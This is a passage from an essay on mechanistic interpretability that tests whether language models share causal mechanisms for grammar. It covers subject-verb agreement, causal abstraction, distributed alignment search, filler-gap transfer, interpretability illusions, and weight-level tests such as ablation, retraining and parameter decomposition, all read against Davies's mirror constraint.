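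In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to compare how two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, represent grammar in 23 languages. For each language they trained probes to detect concepts such as number, gender and tense from the activations in one middle layer, then found the 32 features that most affected each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. Different concepts shared only 13.9% on average, so the overlap between languages isn't just due to features that affect every probe.

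Ablating every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the average accuracy of the probes for Llama to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Because the probes are the researchers' tools and not part of Llama, this result shows that the probes depend on shared features, but leaves open whether Llama uses those features to choose its verbs.

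In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and rarely affected other concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature wasn't enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the probes had less effect on the translations.

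Even the successful cases are ambiguous evidence about agreement. If an edit changes a translation from "the parent was" to "the parents were", the verb still agrees with its subject. The edited feature may have changed the content of the translation, and the ordinary agreement mechanism may then have chosen the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's test is better on this point, because they left the subject unchanged and the verb stopped agreeing with it. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that many languages share features for number, but weaker evidence that the same mechanism chooses the verb in each.

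*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines agreement itself in 29 languages, including four that showed no agreement in the forms tested. Those four are a useful control, since a component that matters just as much in them can't be specific to agreement. The researchers analyse only the items that a model gets right, which helps to isolate the mechanism behind correct verbs but leaves out the errors, where two mechanisms might compete as they seem to in the LSTM.

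### Larger models

The largest models in the intervention studies from 2019 to 2025 had about eight billion parameters. Song and colleagues tested the behaviour of open models with up to 405 billion parameters, so researchers with enough computing power could try these interventions on models of that size. Nobody outside the companies that run closed commercial systems can try them on those systems.

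Even among the small models, some findings depend on size or design. In the larger versions of GPT-2, the highest indirect effects of single neurons were lower and more evenly spread over the layers. XLNet differed from GPT-2 although both are transformers, and the main attention head for agreement was in a different layer in each Gemma model. So we shouldn't expect a much larger model to have two units whose loss destroys long-distance agreement, as the LSTM did. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time in such a model might find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the model has no common mechanism.

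The finding that number lies along a few directions is more likely to carry over. It held in 25 copies of BERT and in three Gemma models, and the features for number in Llama and Aya are directions too. It also doesn't depend on any single neuron, since a direction can involve thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. There is less evidence, at any model size, that one mechanism uses this signal to choose the right form of every verb. The two experiments that most clearly reversed the verb's number used only forms of "be" and "have", whose singular and plural forms a model could learn as separate words. A stronger test would reverse the number signal and check whether the model also adds or drops the "-s" on rare and invented verbs.

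## Causal abstraction as a version of the causal test

The agreement experiments changed something inside a model and checked whether the verb changed. Most did not first state exactly what each change should do if the model has the subject rule. Causal abstraction is a method for stating these predictions exactly and scoring a network against them. It suits Davies's question, which is also about causes.

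### Causal models, alignments and swaps

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that determines its value from the values of its causes. A neural network is a large causal model with a variable for every activation, and a hypothesis about how the network works is a much smaller causal model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*, so the small model has an intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*.

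An alignment pairs each variable in the small model with a set of activations in the network and a function that translates their values into values of the variable. For example, an experimenter might propose that the units at some location *L* hold the value of *S*.

Interchange interventions test the proposal. Each one runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations at *L* with those from another input, the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), *S* changes from 3 to 9, and the small model's output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The network's output should then change to 12 as well. If the network and the small model agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

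A network that added *y* and *z* first would also get every sum right. The choice between the two orders is of the same kind as Quine's between equivalent grammars. Interchange interventions can settle it, but only with suitable inputs. Suppose *L* holds *y* + *z*. Swapping in the source's 5 + 6 = 11 gives 1 + 11 = 12, which the wrong hypothesis also predicts. If we change the source to (4, 5, 7), the hypothesis still predicts 12, but the network gives 1 + 12 = 13.

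Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the small model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical paper, uses this score to measure how closely a small model approximates a network.

Geiger and colleagues also studied a real network, a version of BERT that they trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They hypothesized that it works out how corresponding phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", are related before comparing whole sentences. They took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, tried all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest subset on which every swap had the predicted result. They found sizeable subsets for almost every step of the hypothesis in BERT, which labelled 88% of test examples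 correctly, and much smaller ones in an LSTM that labelled 46% correctly. Probes detected information about how the object phrases were related at almost every location tested, but the swaps succeeded at only a few. Since the experimenters chose each subset because it fitted, the result shows only that BERT sometimes works the way they proposed.

### A network that follows the nearest noun

Agreement provides a simple example of how the choice of inputs can mislead. The openings "the key to the cabinet", "the key to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets" cover every combination of singular and plural for the subject and the other noun. They give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, including each opening paired with itself.

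We hypothesize that a variable for the subject's number determines the verb's number. Suppose the network instead makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Location *L* carries that noun's number, and nothing else affects the verb. We align the subject-number variable with *L* and try every swap. Each cell of the table lists the verb the hypothesis predicts, then the verb the network gives.

| Base (down), source (across) | the key to the cabinet | the key to the cabinets | the keys to the cabinet | the keys to the cabinets |
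|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | is / is | is / are | are / is | are / are |
| the key to the cabinets | is / is | is / are | are / is | are / are |
| the keys to the cabinet | is / is | is / are | are / is | are / are |
| the keys to the cabinets | is / is | is / are | are / is | are / are |

The rows are identical because each swap replaces the only state that affects the verb. The verbs match in 8 of the 16 cells, so the hypothesis scores 50%. If we had tested only the openings without attractors, just the four corner cells would remain, and the same false hypothesis would score 100%.

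Testing on ordinary text wouldn't reveal the problem either. The result of a swap in this network depends only on the source, and about 95% of the subject-verb pairs in Linzen's Wikipedia corpus have no attractor. If we drew our sentences at random from that corpus, the hypothesis would score at least 95%.

A score of 50% is also hard to interpret alone. Suppose another network follows the subject rule but does not use *L*. Swapping *L* never changes its verb, so the hypothesis predicts the verb correctly whenever the base and the source have subjects of the same number, which is again 8 times out of 16. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to "impactful" pairs, those for which the small model predicts a change in the output. On the eight impactful pairs in the table, the nearest-noun network still scores 50%, but the network that ignores *L* scores zero.

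### Searching for a direction

So far we have looked for a variable in particular units, which may be the wrong place if the network uses distributed representations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and reports whether both are true. It has two hidden units:

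*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

It answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, and this is always correct. Suppose we align a variable for the first input with *h*₁, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The swap should make both inputs true. But it changes *h*₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves *h*₂ at 0.94, which gives a total of 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

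The hypothesis is right, but we looked for the variable in the wrong place. The combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals the first input, apart from rounding. If we swap the value of this combination and keep everything else the same, the network outputs "true", as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted result.

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. In its simplest form, it looks for one direction **v**, which we can give a length of 1, and changes the base's activations to

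**h**′ = **h**(base) + (**v** · **h**(source) − **v** · **h**(base)) **v**

This gives the base the source's score along **v** and changes nothing else. The same edit, with "key" as the source, made "keys" singular in the earlier table of invented activations. The network's weights stay fixed while a training procedure adjusts **v** until the swaps produce the results the small model predicts. The experimenter then tests **v** on new pairs. Training a probe, by contrast, uses no information about what the network does with its activations.

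The search can also look for several directions at once. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to look at two pairs of items and judge whether both pairs match or neither does. A small model that computes the two matches separately scored 100%. A variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", also scored 100% in a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another. But the experimenters could split the language model's state into two parts, each recording only which word was present, so the model had stored the two words and had not yet computed how they were related. They could not split the states in this way in the matching task.

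### Comparison with the mirror constraint

Davies's mirror constraint requires derivations to share parts where the speaker's processing shares causes. Causal abstraction has a rough counterpart for each part of his account.

| Davies | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|
| A structured theory of the language | A small causal model |
| An axiom that many derivations use | A variable, with its mechanism, that the model uses for many inputs |
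| A state that helps explain many cases | The activations aligned with that variable |
| Revising the state changes all those cases | Swapping the state's value changes the output as predicted |

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written as a causal model. But to test a grammar this way, researchers have to choose which steps of its derivations to treat as variables. This choice is a linking assumption, like those behind the reaction-time experiments, although it needn't involve any claim about how long the steps take.

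The mirror constraint applies to every sentence the theory covers, but an interchange score applies only to the pairs the experimenter tried. Besides attractors, it matters whether the base and the source are the same kind of sentence. A network might have one mechanism for agreement across a prepositional phrase and another for agreement across a relative clause. If we searched for a direction in each kind separately and swapped only within that kind, both searches could score 100%. To test for a common cause, we have to swap values between the two kinds or try a direction that works for one kind on the other.

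The method gives the right result for Davies's speaker whose memorised sentences share supplies of nutrients. Swapping the state of a supply between two sentences would change nothing, so the supply would fail the test. Swaps therefore test whether a shared cause carries information, which patterns of loss do not.

But swaps can succeed even if the state carries different information from what the hypothesis says. Suppose part of a network records which noun is the subject, in enough detail to tell "keys" from "dogs". Replacing "key" with "keys" there will also replace a singular subject with a plural one, so the verb will change as predicted. Davies requires something common to all plural subjects, and a separate record for each noun doesn't provide it. A single direction leaves less room for such records than a large set of directions.

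A perfect score also gives little evidence of how the network arrived at the value it stores. A network could look up each opening in a memorised list and then write "singular" or "plural" at *L*. Swaps at *L* would always have the predicted effect, even though the verbs after "the keys" and "the dogs" would depend on separate entries in the list. The swaps test only what happens after *L*, so testing what happens before it requires a small model with more variables, such as the number of each noun and which noun is the subject.

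A good score also doesn't rule out common causes that the small model omits, because an alignment may leave some activations without any counterpart in that model (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). The mirror constraint is stricter because it also forbids common causes in the speaker that don't match anything shared in the theory's derivations.

Finally, rival models can score equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose the adding network stores *x*, *y* and *z* separately and adds them all in one step at the end. If we aligned *x* + *y* with the places that store *x* and *y*, every swap would have the predicted result. The same would be true if we aligned *y* + *z* with the places that store *y* and *z*. Both hypotheses would score 100%, although the network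 never calculates either sum. Similarly, a network that stores only the words "dogs", "chase" and "cats" could fit both Grammar 1, which treats "chase cats" as a unit, and Grammar 2, which treats "dogs chase" as one.

This is a serious objection to relying on the score alone, but further experiments can answer it in cases like these. If the network stores only the sum of *x* and *y*, then 4 and 5 should produce the same state as 3 and 6. If it stores the numbers separately, we should be able to change one without changing the other. This is how Geiger and colleagues discovered that the state they thought represented entailment was a record of two words.

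Some rival models are compatible with each other. For example, a model with a variable for the subject's number and a more detailed model with a variable for each noun's number may both be true of the same network. Rival models are a problem for Davies only if they differ on which sentences share a cause.

### Filler-gap sentences

Agreement is a fairly narrow test of grammar. In "I wonder what the lion ate", the word "what" is understood as the object of "ate", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. Many English constructions have fillers and gaps, including "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", and many linguistic theories treat them as sharing some underlying structure.

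In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding directions on a set of 29 tasks that includes filler-gap sentences. Each task pairs grammatical openings that need different continuations. For example, "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs a word such as "him", but with "who" in place of "that", the sentence can end there. For each task, they found directions using 400 examples and tested them on 100 others, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

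They measured how far a swap moved the odds towards the source's continuation. Suppose "is" is ten times as probable as "are" before the swap, and "are" is ten times as probable as "is" after it. The odds have changed by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100, and the effect size is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 4.6.

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effects, but part of its advantage came from the power of the search. Arora and colleagues ran a control in which the "correct" words were "dog" and "give" instead of, say, "he" and "she". Nothing in English makes "dog" the right continuation, so any success on this control shows that the search can force an output on the model. These are the average results for the largest model.

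| Method | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A method's effect on the control can be negative, which is why the last column sometimes exceeds the one before it. With the effect on the control subtracted, the simple probe did better than the search. The search even found effects in an untrained model, which can't yet have any grammatical mechanism. A large effect on the sentences for which the experimenter found a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

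In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied a harder test. They chose seven constructions, including direct questions, relative clauses and sentences like the one about the gazelle, and checked whether a direction found with some of them also worked on the others. For example, a direction might separate "I know who the man liked", which is complete, from "I know that the man liked", which needs an object. They could then try it on "It was the boy that the man liked" and "It was clear that the man liked".

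It often worked. In sentences with one clause, the effect on new constructions was significantly larger than on two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement, which involves a similar distance between words but no gap. The other used ordinary verbs with and without objects, which call for the same kinds of continuation, such as a full stop or "him". The difference from this second control makes it unlikely that the directions just raise the probability of a full stop. The main results come from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger models behaved similarly.

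These results are good evidence that the constructions share some of their causes, but the sharing was uneven. A direction found using sentences whose filler was a person worked better in new sentences whose filler was also a person, and the same was true for things. This held even within one construction, although "who" and "what" questions are supposed to have the same structure.

Directions from common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, perhaps because the model had seen too few rare ones to develop a separate mechanism for them. But directions from relative clauses transferred poorly, although relative clauses are common. Few directions worked well on sentences such as "The bagel, I liked", even though these are rare. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both constructions are grammatically unlike many of the others. Directions from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly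 to two-clause sentences. They worked up to the first verb, then lost much of their effect, and recovered only towards the second verb, where the gap could come.

The Pythia models therefore don't seem to have one rule that treats every filler and gap alike. Boguraev and colleagues ask, "How causally systematic should a syntactic behavior be for it to be rule-like?" They note that human behaviour also varies and that most theories of syntax allow exceptions. That is a fair reply to someone who expects a perfect common factor, but we would need similar evidence from human speakers to know whether different constructions share causes to the same degree in people.

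Later work has extended the method to limits on gaps and to other languages. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports that, in certain sentences with coordinated verb phrases, models use a more general filler-gap mechanism, which is blocked when the resulting sentence would be unacceptable. If so, the mechanism and the limits on it are partly separate, as they are in many grammars. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of search in several languages. German and Dutch put the verb of an embedded clause at the end, so its templates can't match their sentences to those of the other languages at every position.

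### Misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along a direction can change a model's output in the predicted way without using the model's normal mechanism. Suppose that unit A is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit B is always 0 in ordinary sentences, but setting it to 1 would make the network choose "are". The network normally uses other units to choose its verbs.

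We can also swap the score along the direction that gives A and B equal weight. The two units have the values (−1, 0) for a singular base and (1, 0) for a plural source, so the swap adds 1 to both units and the base's values become (0, 1). Unit B is now active, and the network changes its verb to "are". But swapping A alone would not change the verb, and neither would swapping B alone, since B is 0 in both sentences. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the changed verb that we had found where the network stores the subject's number.

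Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations anyone would want to accept. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they had trained and evaluated their directions.

Wu and colleagues may be right about those cases, but the two-unit network shows that the problem is possible in principle. The problem matters here because the causal test concerns what explains the network's ordinary verbs, and unit B plays no part in producing them. Similarly, the mechanism that copied corrections between memory cells played no part in understanding a sentence. An experimenter can check for this problem by seeing whether a swap produces activations that never occur in ordinary sentences. Holding B at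 its normal value of 0 during the swap would also show that the change of verb depended on B.

### Alignments without limits

Distributed alignment search usually assumes that a network encodes a variable along directions in its activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs the task.

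The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of words are, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order. The important assumptions are that every input leaves a different pattern of activation in each layer, and that in each layer some pattern leads to each possible output. An alignment with no limits on its complexity can then work like a lookup table. Because each pattern identifies the input that produced it, the alignment can match every swap with a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would give after that swap. The agreement between the network and the algorithm would then come from the alignment.

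The problem also arises with alignments that researchers can find in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on completing openings like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task, but a flexible alignment fitted the proposed algorithm to models of every size. It even reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. In the task about matching items, ordinary directions fitted a small network much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with flexible alignments, so the fit no longer indicated where in the network the variables were.

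Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that the method is useless. When they restricted it to directions, the score for the mango task rose only as the model learned the task. They admit that they can't formally justify preferring directions for this reason, and that the score for directions sometimes exceeded the model's own performance.

Davies's account offers a better reason for the preference. A single unit can respond to a score along a direction, but a complicated function that only the researcher's alignment calculates may have no such effect on anything in the network. This reason isn't decisive, because several units together can respond to more complicated patterns, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in this way. But anyone who proposes a more complicated code should show which part of the network responds to it.

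Testing the alignment on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible alignment for the mango task on names that were not in its training data, its score was low. The alignment had apparently been fitted to particular names, much as a speaker who memorises a list learns particular sentences. In some of their other experiments, alignments did generalise to new examples, so passing such a test isn't proof either. But the more the new cases differ from the ones used to find the alignment, the harder it is to explain success by the power of the search. So the incomplete transfer between filler-gap constructions is better evidence of a common cause than a perfect score on one construction would be.

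## Tests on the weights: learning, damage and retraining

An interchange intervention changes a network's activations while it processes one sentence and has no effect on the next. A speaker of Evans's language, by contrast, keeps her state for "a" even when she is asleep. In a network, only the weights last in this way.

Experiments on activations give some evidence about the weights. If raising the score along the number direction always makes "are" more likely, the weights that respond to the score must do so in much the same way each time. But we learn less about how the weights produce the score. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly objects that activation-based methods show what was active for a given input and what it did, but don't divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms.

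Some ablations are in effect tests on weights. Setting a unit to zero for every sentence, as Lakretz and colleagues did in their LSTM, has the same effect as deleting every connection that leads out of it. However, a single unit's weights may be only part of a mechanism, or may belong to several.

To find evidence of lasting states, Evans and Davies looked at what a speaker learns, loses or revises together. Researchers can collect the same evidence from networks, in some ways more easily than from people, because they can control all of a network's training data and can damage or retrain as many copies as they like.

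### Learning

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from scratch and tracked how its attention heads developed. Once trained, BERT has heads that focus on a word's syntactic neighbours, such as the subject of a verb. Chen and colleagues measured how well they could recover the grammatical links in a sentence from which words each head attended to. In each of three runs, this measure rose sharply and BERT's score on the minimal pairs in BLiMP began to climb soon afterwards, all between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

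They then changed the training procedure to see whether the attention pattern mattered. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to reduce became

loss = prediction error + *λ* × (attention to syntactic neighbours)

A positive *λ* discourages the pattern and a negative *λ* encourages it. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary BERT chose the grammatical sentence in 74% of BLiMP pairs, while a version trained with a positive *λ* throughout chose it in 67%. Encouraging the pattern also gave 74%, but made the model worse at predicting words.

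Chen and colleagues argue that changing a network's training shows whether it needed a trait in order to learn. Interventions on the finished network can't show this, because a trait may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, but so entangled with everything else that removing it does harm.

They conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. This seems too strong, because the version without it still scored 17 points above guessing. The penalty also discourages a verb from attending to its subject for any reason, so it may have blocked useful information and not just a grammatical mechanism. We would expect such a sudden improvement if BERT acquired something general, but 10,000 steps of 256 passages each also give it plenty of time to learn many separate things.

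Another way to study learning is to remove a construction from the training text and see whether the network learns it anyway. Patil and colleagues did this in 2024 for 15 of the phenomena in BLiMP, filtering out the sentences that directly illustrate each one. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, describe the effects of this filtering as generally modest. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which also presents this work, reports that LSTMs generalised as well as transformers, and concludes that memorising the training data can't fully explain the models' success.

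Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found the same for a single rare construction, in phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun. Models learned it even from text that contained no true examples, with help from related constructions. (In "a few days", for instance, "a" also comes before a plural noun.)

Not every study finds such generalisation. Dai and colleagues report that Oba and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found only weak effects. Yamaguchi and colleagues' models scored close to chance after training on text without intervening noun phrases. Patil and colleagues filtered out one phenomenon at a time, so a model that saw no attractors in relative clauses could presumably still learn from attractors in phrases like "to the cabinets".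 This may explain why their results differ from Yamaguchi and colleagues', although the two groups also trained their models differently.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence for a construction from the training text had no consistent effect on LSTMs or transformers. Removing it may sometimes help, because the sentences that illustrate the construction can be complex, and removing them leaves simpler text.

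Dai and colleagues tried to identify the indirect evidence. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preference for grammatical sentences would change if a particular training sentence counted for slightly more. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they took the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't illustrate it directly, about 2.5% of the training text, and trained new models without them. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true of every phenomenon in all five models, and the median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

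The losses were also fairly specific. Removing the sentences that mattered for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other by a median of 0.3. Accuracy on other phenomena fell by an average of 2.2 points within the same broad category, such as agreement, and 0.4 points outside it. When Dai and colleagues grouped the phenomena by how many influential sentences they shared, those involving subject-verb agreement formed a branch of their own. However, the largest losses were generally on phenomena the models had barely learned in the first place.

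These results are good evidence that models learn about one kind of agreement from others, much as Evans's speaker learns 19 sentences from one. They are weaker evidence that a single state in the trained network handles all these kinds, because the network might have learned several copies of that state from the same sentences, like the speaker who stores ten copies of what "a" stands for. To find out which it has, we have to damage or change the network after training.

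### Damage

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for parts of a network that they could delete separately. They trained a small version of BERT to pick the odd sentence out of four. Three followed a rule, for example that subject and verb are both singular ("the farmer near the parent is old"), and the fourth broke it ("the senator to the side of the parents are young"). The network could do this by working out the number of the subject and the number of the verb separately, or by learning to recognise whole patterns.

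To tell these apart, they kept the trained weights fixed and searched for a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or deleted. They looked for one that kept few weights but left a network able to detect the subject's number, whatever the verb was. They ran a similar search for the verb. Then they deleted the weights that a mask had kept and tested what remained. If the subject's number has its own part of the network, deleting that part should ruin performance on sentences that are odd because of their subject but not harm performance on those that are odd because of their verb.

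Deleting the subject's weights had this effect, and the difference was statistically significant, but the difference for the verb's weights was not. Networks that had already learned to predict words separated the two more reliably than networks trained from scratch.

The deletions were essential to the experiment because the search for masks can find a smaller network that does the task even when the weights are random, as Lepori and colleagues showed. But deleting those weights didn't produce the expected pattern of losses, and with BERT it often produced the opposite pattern.

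Deleting the weights selected by a mask can remove one ability and leave the others intact even if those weights are unrelated to each other. If we searched the memory of Evans's speaker who has memorized the list for whatever she needs to understand the ten sentences about John, we would find ten separate entries, and deleting them would remove exactly those ten sentences. To detect a common cause, we would have to find the mask using sentences with some nouns and then see whether deleting its weights also affects sentences with other nouns. Lepori and colleagues drew their training and test sentences from the same templates and vocabulary, so their experiment doesn't provide this test.

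The subject was also always the second word of the sentence, so the network only had to check that word's number. Lepori and colleagues point this out, and say they were interested in whether the network divides up the task, not in how it carries out each part. Their study is therefore some evidence that a network can store one word's number separately from another's, but not evidence that it has a general way of finding subjects.

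The parts also varied widely in size. In the networks trained from scratch, the mask for the subject kept between 0.4% and 1.3% of the weights when the rule concerned plural sentences, and between 2.5% and 21% when it concerned singular ones.

### Revision

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, came closer to Davies's idea of revision. People who have just read several sentences with a certain structure come to expect that structure. Prasad and colleagues produced a similar effect in 75 LSTMs by training them further on 20 sentences of one type, such as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country". They then measured how much this raised the probability that the networks gave to other sentences. These sentences had different nouns and verbs, so repetition of those words could not explain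 any increase.

They compared five types of relative clause with sentences that joined two verb phrases with "and". For each class of sentence they calculated

ratio = (improvement on sentences in the class) / (improvement on sentences outside it)

If training on one type of relative clause improved the others by 0.6 and the sentences with "and" by 0.4, the ratio would be 1.5. Ratios above 1 suggest that the network's weights encode the class as a group.

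Training on any type of relative clause helped most with that type, and helped more with other relative clauses than with sentences containing "and". But networks with no earlier training also showed ratios above 1 after seeing the 20 sentences, presumably because of shared words like "that" and "by". The trained networks did better than this baseline for groups that shared such words, but not for relative clauses as a whole, which have no such word in common. The ratios were also lower in networks that had trained on more text.

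*Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) states the assumption behind this method, that a network must represent a structure if training on it makes the network assign a higher probability to further examples. The results from the untrained networks are a reason to be careful with that assumption.

Prasad and colleagues also found no evidence that networks that grouped relative clauses together were better at agreement across them, so the study doesn't connect the shared expectations to the mechanism that chooses verbs. The retraining changed how often the network expected a structure rather than which sentences were right, whereas Davies's speaker revises what a word means.

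An agreement version of the test could continue training a model on a few sentences with reversed agreement and no attractors, such as "the dogs is asleep" and "the dog are asleep", then compare its choice between "is" and "are" before and after. The result would depend on what the model had already learned.

| What the model has | the dogs (taught) | the wolves | the wolves near the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
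| A separate entry for each noun | are → is | are → are | are → are |
| One mechanism for adjacent subjects, another for distant ones | are → is | are → is | are → are |
| One mechanism for all subjects | are → is | are → is | are → is |
| A nearest-noun rule | are → is | are → is | is → are |

Real changes would be matters of degree. If *L* is the logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by that of "is", we could define

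spread = (change in *L* for an untaught opening) / (change in *L* for a taught one)

For example, if retraining lowers *L* from 3 to −1 after "the dogs" and from 3 to 0 after "the wolves", the spread is −3/−4 = 0.75. A spread near 0 suggests separate causes, and a spread near 1 suggests a shared one. The spread for "the wolves near the tree" would be near −1 under the nearest-noun rule.

A high spread might mean only that the model has swapped "is" and "are" at the last step, which would change its answers everywhere, however it finds subjects. Testing it on "greet" and "greets" would help to rule this out. Even with that ruled out, a high spread would show only that the cases share some stage of processing, since the network might find nearby and distant subjects in different ways and then pass the results to the same place.

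A low spread would be weaker evidence, because the model might learn "the dogs is" as an exception without changing its rule, as English speakers do with irregular verbs. Training it on many different nouns would make this less likely. Editing stored facts raises a similar problem.

### Dividing the weights into parts

All of these tests begin with a pattern that the experimenter has chosen, such as agreement. Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide the weights into functional parts first and then asks what each part does. A network keeps its weights in tables, or matrices, that convert one list of activations into another. The method rewrites each matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

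*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Given activations **h**, the first piece calculates the score **v**₁ · **h** and adds **u**₁, multiplied by that score, to the output. Each piece therefore responds to one direction and writes to another, as the reply to Davies about directions requires, but it is a lasting part of the network.

A matrix can be divided like this in many ways, so the method needs further conditions. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any particular input. Deleting the others, in whole or in part, should not change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues made this last condition stricter in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) by searching for the combinations of deletions that would do the most damage. Earlier work had tested random combinations.

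If the method works, it offers a fairly direct test of the mirror constraint. We could list the pieces of the network needed for each sentence, then check whether two sentences share pieces when a grammar's derivations of them share steps. However, because the method requires that few pieces be needed, it favors a network made of separable parts and may exaggerate how separable they are.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. One piece they examined responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and another responds to the word "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", as in "it is unusual". A third piece, which responds mainly to "there", has a similar effect in sentences like "there is a problem". These pieces work across many sentences, so they are plausible common causes of a grammatical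 kind.

But they don't amount to a rule about subjects, because a linking verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better model could have a better detector, and leave open whether their model is too small or the detector comes too early in the network. Their detailed studies of how pieces combine to produce an output cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets, not subject-verb agreement.

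Researchers can train a network to be easier to divide into parts than an ordinary one. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well, and that deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models, but not in ordinary ones.

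The main sparse model in that work handles computer code, so it provides no direct evidence about English grammar. If a sparse model trained on English had a single mechanism for finding subjects, we would know that a network can learn one from text. We would still have to show that ordinary models learn the same mechanism, since sparse models might learn it because of the restriction on their weights.

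## Redundant and partial mechanisms

An ordinary network might find subjects with one mechanism, with several that can each do the whole job, or with many crude ones that do it only together. It could produce the same verbs in all three cases. Experiments that remove one part at a time can give misleading results in the second and third cases.

### Backup parts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

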